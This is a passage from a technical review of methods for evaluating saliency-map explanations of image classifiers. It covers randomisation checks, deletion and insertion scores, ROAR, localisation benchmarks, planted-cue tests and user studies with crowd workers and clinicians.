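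A useless method can also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a common similarity measure, SSIM, which contains this factor:

(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

C is a small constant. If a method outputs random noise, its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, so the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low, which is an excellent result on this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. This evidence is therefore weaker than it sounds.

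A map may also stay partly the same after randomisation and still be faithful. If only the upper layers are randomised and the lower ones still don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so a faithful map stays blank there. Some networks have skip connections, which carry features past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores remained correlated with the original scores, and the map hardly changed.

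In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient methods on a test that covered parts of the image and compared the changes in the classifier's output with the map. They conclude that randomisation shouldn't be the only reason for choosing or rejecting a method, and it is certainly a poor way to rank methods. But a map that hardly changes when every layer is randomised is a serious warning for anyone who wants to debug a classifier, since it would probably look the same for a classifier that had learned the wrong thing.

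### Deleting and inserting regions

The next test checks whether the regions a map ranks highest affect the classifier's score most. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two versions that most later work uses, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the class after each step. The area under the resulting curve is the deletion score, and lower is better. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

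Suppose a photograph of a grebe has four equal regions, and the probability of "grebe" is 0.9 at first. As the regions disappear in the order given by one map, it falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and its area is a quarter of the average of the values at either end:

0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30

With a poorer order, the values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

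0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.55

A low deletion score shows that removing the top-ranked regions quickly disrupts the classifier, but not that those regions held the evidence, because the fill that replaces them can add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. They used blur for insertion to avoid such shapes, but constant grey for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer small blurred regions from their surroundings. Their stated aim in deletion is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which differs slightly from removing evidence.

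The two versions also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. It prefers deletion, which starts close to the real photograph. The ImageNet scores in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) show how far the rankings can diverge:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
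|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI, which scores whole regions | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.28 | 0.014 |

Relevance propagation ranks last of these four on insertion and first on deletion. The scores also vary a lot between images. For example, RISE's insertion score has a standard deviation of 0.26, about half its average.

That variation matters to a user with a single image to explain. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each image as a judge that ranks several explanation methods, and measured how well the judges agreed:

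α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. In tests on a small convolutional network, a version of deletion and a related measure gave scores that could be unreliable for individual maps, and the two measures didn't capture the same property. The scores also depended on whether pixels were filled with the average colour or with random colours. A method with the best average score may therefore give a poor map for a particular photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting several measures, including where they disagree.

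### Removing the marked regions and retraining

A classifier can fail on an image with missing pixels simply because it wasn't trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, got 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way got 63.53% right, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

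Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses this kind of retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training several times, and compare the result with a random ranking of pixels.

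A map scores better the further accuracy falls. Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random ranking on three collections of photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

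Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the inputs in reverse order of importance. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the 12 uninformative inputs, which made the reversed ranking look good. When they retrained the model, as ROAR requires, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs.

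This is a good argument for retraining if the aim is to find informative inputs. But all 16 inputs also shared a random disturbance, and the linear model probably used the other 12 to estimate and subtract it. In that case the original model did depend on them, and the test without retraining gave the correct result for that model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the map. It comes closer to measuring where the data contain information than what a particular classifier uses.

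ROAR also rewards the shape of a map. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo compared two kinds of removal on bird photographs, neither of which uses a classifier or looks at the image. The figures are accuracy after retraining:

| What they removed | 10% of the image | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

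The random rectangle scores far better as an explanation under ROAR, because a network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a missing block. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of various methods before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, since the blur filter has no access to it. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, the later version that disguises the removed area.

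A two-pixel image shows how this can happen. Suppose each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. A map that changes with the classifier may mark either pixel, so removing the marked one sometimes leaves the label readable. If a rule always marks the first pixel, removing that pixel always makes the label unreadable, so the rule gets a perfect ROAR result even though it contains no information about any classifier.

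Some earlier ROAR results may need to be re-examined. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its maps was enough to match Grad-CAM on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, so shape may also explain part of their success. A builder who uses ROAR should include random rectangles as a baseline and blur every method's maps to the same degree. ROAR also can't detect encoding or score an individual map.

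### Comparing the map with the object

Many papers measure how well a map matches an object that people have outlined. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest point falls inside a box around the object. A stricter score measures what share of the map's total value lies within the object's exact outline.

Petsiuk and colleagues explain why neither proves faithfulness. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map will mark the road and score worse than a map that marks only the car, even though the second map omits part of the reason. Żołna and colleagues found the reverse problem in their experiment, where an explainer outlined objects accurately without explaining any particular classifier. Good localisation is useful evidence only when the builder already knows that the classifier relies on the object.

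The score can also be too easy. In the benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks by Nishankar and colleagues, which used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a random point fell inside the object's box 61% of the time, because the objects are large and usually central. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it scored at least 92%. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad on both scores:

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
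|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a shrunken grid) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box every time, but only about half of the map's value was on the object. No method put more than 60% of its map's value on the object for any network. By this outline score, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The outline score is also biased, because many Grad-CAM maps have only 7×7 cells and can't follow an outline closely, however faithful they are.

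On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. This network uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and its last features are spread more evenly across the image. Grad-CAM's map still has a sharp peak, but often in the wrong place.

### Testing thirteen methods on eight networks

In the same benchmark, a method's rank on one network was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game scores on each network and correlated the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

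They also measured how much each map changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM++ was one of the most stable methods on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.19 (lower is better), but scored 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a combination of higher derivatives that can come close to zero when every patch influences every other. A rerun on 100 images gave a median of 2.0 and a worst value of 523, so a few extreme images dominate the average. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation. Reports of such scores should therefore specify the code and the layer.

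The most worrying result comes from faithfulness correlation, a standard test that hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the total importance of those pixels in the map. Average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and the methods' ranks varied so much across networks that the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

This result may reflect a weakness in the test rather than in the maps. Nishankar and colleagues hid 224 pixels at a time, less than half a per cent of the image, and only 20 times per image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual images varied by almost exactly that much. They also took the absolute value of every map beforehand, so evidence against the label counted as evidence for it. They limit their conclusion to these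 settings. The toolkit they used hides 100 sets of pixels per image by default, which would cut the chance variation to about 0.10, so builders have good reason not to lower that number to save time.

A second faithfulness test, which removes pixels in larger groups, separated the methods a little better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). It also gave Grad-CAM a positive score on ResNet-50 and a negative one on MaxViT-S, another transformer.

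Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a default for locating objects because it takes little compute, except on networks with linear attention. This recommendation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful to the classifier. They tested only eight networks, so their statistics can detect only large differences between methods. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain every difference in the results.

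### Planting a known cue

All the tests so far lack a right answer to compare the map with. A builder can create one by planting a shortcut:

1. Add a cue, such as a grey square, to the training images of one class, and train a classifier on them.
2. Confirm that the classifier uses the cue, by adding it to images of other classes and removing it from images of this one.
3. Explain the classifier's decisions, and measure how much of each map falls on the cue.
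4. Train another classifier on images where the square is equally common in every class, and check that its maps mostly ignore the square.

A builder who skips the second step may blame the explanation for the classifier's behaviour. Feghahati and colleagues ran this check by adding their digit classifier's square to other digits, and the classifier passed. The clothing classifiers that Dembinsky and colleagues retrained still relied partly on their coloured square, so a correct map for them would mark both the square and other parts of the image.

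The last step identifies methods that mark any conspicuous square. Varying the square's position also helps, because otherwise a map that always highlights one corner would pass. The cue should be larger than a cell of the map, or a coarse method will fail because its resolution is too low.

A pass shows that the method can find this kind of cue in this kind of network. It is the most direct evidence of faithfulness among the five tests, but it doesn't show that the method can find every shortcut. A method that finds a grey square may miss a faint texture, and no map of regions can properly show that a classifier relies on the tint of the whole photograph.

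### Are patch-level readings of transformers an illusion?

Planted objects also helped test a popular way of reading vision transformers. A transformer classifier usually labels an image by applying its final layer to the class token. Applying the same layer to each patch gives a score for a class such as "grebe" at every position, without gradients or extra training. Many people assume that the patches showing the grebe will score highest.

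Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on photographs with outlined objects. For each network, they counted the images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background. The object scored higher in more than two-thirds of the images for 19 of 25 classifiers. For four others, it scored higher in less than a third, so their maps were mostly inverted. The maps were also inverted for all 41 CLIP-type networks, with the object scoring higher in between 1.5% and 22.5% of the images.

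| Classifier | Object scored above background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, usual training | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 (smaller version) | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |

The first two classifiers have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but opposite maps. In DINOv2-L/14, the maps differed between animals and other objects. To check whether the maps were inverted only because feature values were larger on one side of the outline, Schaffer and colleagues rescored the patches in a way that ignores the size of the values. The maps stayed inverted.

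On photographs, this is still a localisation test, so a map that favours the background could be faithful to a classifier that uses the background. The artificial images rule that out because their backgrounds were noise that carried no information about the label. Each image was 20×20 pixels and contained an 8×8 object at a random position. Small transformers trained on these images still produced all three kinds of map. Objects that varied less than the noise tended to give correct maps, and objects that varied more tended to give inverted ones. When the variation was similar, the maps usually separated object and background poorly. Changing only the random starting weights sometimes changed the kind of map.

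Schaffer and colleagues also prove that the training loss alone can't prevent this. They construct a one-layer transformer that solves a simple classification task perfectly, with weights that depend on a number α. The class scores are identical for every α that is either positive or at most −1. But the patch scores are higher on average for the object if α is positive and for the background if α is −1 or below, and they barely differ between the two if α is very large in either direction. This shows that a perfect classifier can have a misleading patch map, though the model is far simpler than a real network and doesn't predict which kind of map a real one will have.

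"Illusion" is a fair word for the assumption that these readings work without being checked, but the results cover only this way of reading patches, not gradient methods or trained explainers. The results may also explain why the patch scores of Yoshikawa and colleagues' CLIP-based classifiers correlated slightly negatively with KernelSHAP before training on reference maps. A builder can check an untrained patch map by hiding its highest-scoring patches. If the map is inverted and the classifier relies on the object, the class score will barely fall.

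### What a trained explainer needs

Most of these tests need some adjustment for a trained explainer.

| Test | Does it work on a trained explainer? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Not by itself | Retrain the explainer against another classifier |
| Deletion and insertion | Yes | A fill not used in training, and another test if the explainer trained on these scores |
| ROAR | Yes, but it requires many new classifiers | Random rectangles and equally blurred maps |
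| Object outlines | Yes, as a check on localisation | An explainer that isn't tied to one classifier, for comparison |
| Planted cue | Yes | Images with the cue in the explainer's training data |

Randomising the classifier's weights does not change the map if the explainer receives only the image and the label. If the explainer receives the classifier's features, randomising the weights scrambles its input. Neither result shows whether the explainer learned anything specific about the classifier.

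Retraining the explainer against a different classifier, with the same architecture, images and settings, tests whether its maps depend on what the original classifier learned. A classifier with random weights is the easiest to get, but its output may hardly respond to the mask. The new explainer might then return a blank map, which would differ from the original without proving much. A classifier trained on shuffled labels, as in Adebayo and colleagues' second test, is better because it has at least learned to make confident predictions on its training images. If the new explainer still draws neat outlines around the objects, the original outlines probably depend little on what the first classifier learned.

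Two classifiers with different planted cues make the best comparison, since the builder knows how their maps should differ. The explainer should keep any pre-trained parts it normally has, because those parts may enable it to find objects without the classifier's help.

To measure how much the maps vary by chance, the builder also needs to train the explainer twice against the same classifier. If the explainer's maps for two very different classifiers are as similar as its maps from two runs on one classifier, the maps do not depend on the classifier. Trędowicz and colleagues made a similar comparison with optimised masks and found that masks from two runs on one transformer overlapped far more than masks from two different networks.

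This control multiplies the training time. ViT Shapley's explainer took 19 hours to train on a ten-class dataset, so three more runs would take over two days. A smaller training set may be enough, since Phang and colleagues lost little accuracy with ten images per class. A jointly trained system has no separate classifier to replace, so the builder has to retrain the whole system with the planted cue. The builder also has to run a separate network, such as EVAL-X, on the selected pixels to check for encoding.

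## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still be useless to the person reading it. A mask may correctly show that the classifier relied on a grebe's head, yet leave a birdwatcher no better at noticing a wrong label. Finding out takes a study with people, and such studies ask at least four different questions:

- Do people like the explanation?
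- Can they predict the classifier's output from it?
- Can they tell right decisions from wrong ones?
- Do they decide better with it than with the label alone?

The bird watchers who ranked sentences and the radiologists who ranked selections of pixels answered only the question of which explanations people like, which is a poor substitute for the other questions. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave their highest rating to a bounding box combined with a written report. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses.

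### Early tests with encouraging results

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its decisions. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

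The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have just noticed more the second time. Snow is also a shortcut that is easy to recognise once a map has marked it.

For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers to compare AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate. The workers saw explanations from both networks for photographs that both had labelled correctly, so they could not use the labels to tell which network was better. They rated which one seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues later found that both methods still draw a recognisable bird when the network's weights are random, so the workers may have been judging which pictures looked cleaner. The workers were also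 not asked to spot wrong labels.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a more careful version of the wolf test as part of a study with 1,150 crowd workers. In each of three rounds, workers saw five photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Some workers also saw a saliency map with each of the labeled photographs. Nobody saw a map while predicting, so a map that merely encoded the label could not help.

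One group of workers learned from maps that only marked visually conspicuous regions and were unrelated to the classifier. This group controls for the possibility that any map makes people pay more attention. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests.

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a background shortcut | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
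| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people find the background shortcut, which supports the early LIME result in a test with a proper control. The input gradient was the best of the six methods on the leaves, although it was one of the weakest on the wolves. None of the six helped with the foxes, where the classifier got half of the examples wrong.

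Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the classifier used but not what it detected there. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know which ear shape the classifier associates with each species. Consistent with their suggestion, the marked regions looked more alike for the two foxes than for the classes in the other tasks. With only three tasks, this explanation is plausible but not established. It is still a reason to try sentences or counterfactual images when classes differ in fine detail.

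They also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The methods that scored best on deletion were not the most useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people detect errors, using 950 crowd workers in groups of 50. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have explanations built in: ProtoPNet, a related prototype network called ProtoTree, and BagNet, which scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores.

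In one task, workers saw a prediction about a bird with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate species and tried to pick the correct species, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names to stop workers from using their own knowledge of birds.

| Method | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct species, classifier right | Picked the correct species, classifier wrong |
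|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

Workers shown Grad-CAM explanations believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. They usually picked out the correct species when the classifier was right, but they did no better than guessing when it was wrong, which is when users most need help.

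The study hid the names, so it had no group that saw only the label and can't show whether people would have believed fewer wrong predictions without explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also questions the results for the prototype networks, objecting that *HIVE* hides the strength of each match and groups the prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't work that way.

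The workers still valued explanations. In a low-risk setting, they would on average have given up explanations only for a classifier that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and in a high-risk setting, only for one that was 10.9 points more accurate.

Recent evidence suggests that some heat maps contain little information about a classifier's errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested this without human readers. The maps changed when the classifiers moved to another hospital, but they didn't identify the classifiers' errors. For a convolutional network, the relationship between how plausible a map looked and whether the diagnosis was right reversed between hospitals. A doctor who learned to trust plausible maps at one hospital could be misled at the other.

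### Maps compared with the label alone

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the control that *HIVE* lacks. They recruited 320 lay people, about half for ImageNet photographs and half for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 test photographs with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, with small changes designed to make the classifier fail.

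One group saw only the label and confidence. Each of the other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbations, a map of the most prominent object, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The prominent-object map came from a separate network that used no information from the classifier. The final column of the table leaves out the adversarial images.

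| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Wrong dog labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% | 32.5% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% | 46.2% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, adding Grad-CAM to the label barely improved people's accuracy, and Grad-CAM was no better than a map made without the classifier. The similar photographs helped significantly more than either map. On dogs, people were significantly less accurate with the similar photographs or Extremal Perturbations than with the label alone. The photographs often showed a breed that a lay person couldn't tell from the correct one.

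The results change when Nguyen and colleagues drop the adversarial images and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full datasets. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, accepting its own label when its confidence exceeded the best threshold, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a map were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dogs, the similar photographs moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, at 82.9%, and were the only aid with which people beat the classifier alone (81.1%).

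The reversal on dogs occurs largely because people who saw similar photographs accepted more labels. They accepted 97% of the correct labels in which the classifier was confident, compared with 87% for people who saw only the label. Such cases make up 71% of the dog photographs, so accepting more labels helped overall, even though these people also accepted more wrong ones.

### Choosing a method by its automatic score

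Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether maps that locate the object well lead to better decisions. For each correctly classified photograph, they correlated people's accuracy with three localisation scores, including the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbations on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at a correlation of 0.22, the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

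These correlations are probably somewhat too low, because only about two people judged each photograph with each method, which makes the accuracy figures rough and weakens any correlation. They also compare photographs within one method, whereas a builder usually has to choose between methods. But Colin and colleagues compared methods using deletion and found no useful relationship either. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction. A builder can reasonably use automatic scores to reject maps that don't match the classifier, but has no good reason to expect the highest-scoring map to help users most.

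### Studies with clinicians

Medical imaging now has the largest body of studies with professional users. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of these studies, which included 861 clinicians. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, the median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

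Some of the reported improvements also have little to do with explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they saw a classifier's prediction and a saliency map, but it was 87.7% with the prediction alone. The 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant.

The results of *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* are even harder to interpret. Three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of that gain may have come from reading the scans a second time, and the study describes no reading with the classifier's label alone.

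Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, separated the effects. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, looked for early diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The study was designed so that the classifier, a version of BagNet, was wrong on a quarter of the images. Its explanations were boxes around the regions with the strongest evidence of disease.

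| | No AI | Label and confidence | Label, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the label. The boxes may have helped with mild disease, but the difference from the label alone could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues report a highly significant benefit from the boxes on images the classifier got right, which is hard to reconcile with an overall gain of about ten correct readings in 360.

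The time saving is more convincing. Readers were also faster on images the classifier got wrong, where speed isn't clearly a benefit. The study found no loss of accuracy on those images, but with only 90 such readings for each kind of support, it could easily have missed a ten-point drop.

Other results are mixed. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) describes a trial with 4,302 lay people in which explanations improved performance, but participants classified written radiology reports, rather than images, as normal or abnormal. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

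The type of explanation and the user's level of experience seem to matter too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography study in which explanations based on image features helped radiologists more than prototypes did. This is roughly the opposite of the ImageNet result, where similar photographs worked better than maps. The paper also describes a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

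### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Over-reliance means accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by giving the user a reason to agree, and a fluent explanation can sound as good for a wrong answer as for a right one. The dog study gives direct evidence because it included a group that saw no explanations. That group accepted 66.7% of the labels on unaltered photographs, whereas people who also saw Extremal Perturbations or similar photographs accepted just over 73%.

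Ud Din and colleagues found only six medical studies that explicitly tested for this effect, for instance by including cases the classifier had got wrong. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. In another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, although helping people do so is one of the main reasons for providing explanations. This doesn't mean that the explanations caused the harm, since the bias would have misled people anyway.

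The two positive results in the review came from designs meant to keep people from agreeing with the system too easily, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also describes an experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. A builder worried about over-reliance may therefore gain more from changing how the system presents its answer than from improving the explainer.

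### Scoring explanations for people who can't see the image

A blind person who asks a vision-language model about a photograph can't check the explanation against the picture. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to help by showing two scores with each explanation. To compute visual fidelity, a language model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and another model answers them by looking at the image:

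visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The procedure hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation, then uses a separate model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the given answer / total support for all options

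In one example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph shows noon, citing a clock and short shadows. Half of the details in its explanation match the photograph, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, and the other options hardly at all. Contrastiveness is noon's share of the total, about 0.98 / 1.72 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a clear sign that the answer may be wrong.

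He and colleagues tested the scores on sighted people who couldn't see the image. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, half of which the model LLaVA had answered wrongly. Each group had 30 people, who judged whether LLaVA's answers were right or said they were unsure. Accuracy in the table excludes "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the answer and explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
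|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product improved people's accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. But a random score also reduced their acceptance of wrong answers, by 10 points, apparently because any score makes people more doubtful. The random score led people to reject more right answers too, so their accuracy barely changed. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the real scores are informative than the drop in wrong answers accepted. Even with the real scores, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

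In a follow-up study, the explanations gave people the confidence to decide but barely improved their accuracy. Participants first saw only the answer, and then the explanation. Averaged over seven groups, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24%, while accuracy among the remaining responses rose only from 59% to 60%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

The study didn't test the model's confidence as an alternative to the scores. On these multiple-choice questions, LLaVA's confidence was better calibrated than the product (it matched the actual share of right answers more closely), but the product separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. On a harder set of questions, the confidence was much less reliable. Anyone who adopts the scores should compare them with the model's confidence on the intended task, since the confidence takes almost no effort to show.

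### Designing a sound study

Suppose a builder has trained an explainer that produces masks for a bird classifier, and wants to know whether the masks help birdwatchers decide when to accept its labels. A reasonable study would work like this:

1. Recruit birdwatchers and assign them to three groups at random. Everyone sees the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. One group sees nothing else, another also sees the explainer's mask, and the remaining group sees a mask from a network that finds prominent objects without using the classifier.
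2. Choose photographs so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, and mix them in random order.
3. Ask whether each label is right, without giving feedback, and record the time taken.
4. Report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels.

Adding a group without any AI can show whether the label itself helps, but that group can't replace the label-only group. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* uses a variation that suits small numbers of experts. Participants first classify each face unaided, then see it again with either the prediction alone or the prediction and a saliency map. This shows how much each person's decisions change, and both groups get a second look.

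Right and wrong labels need separate figures because overall accuracy depends on how often the classifier errs. Suppose the label-only group accepts 80% of right labels and rejects 60% of wrong ones, while the mask group accepts 90% and rejects 40%. In the study, where half of the labels are wrong, the masks appear harmful because accuracy is 65% with them and 70% without. For a classifier that is right 84% of the time, the same behaviour gives 82% with masks and 77% without. Whether the masks are worth having then depends on how much harm accepting a wrong label does.

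The number of participants follows from the standard formula for comparing two averages:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

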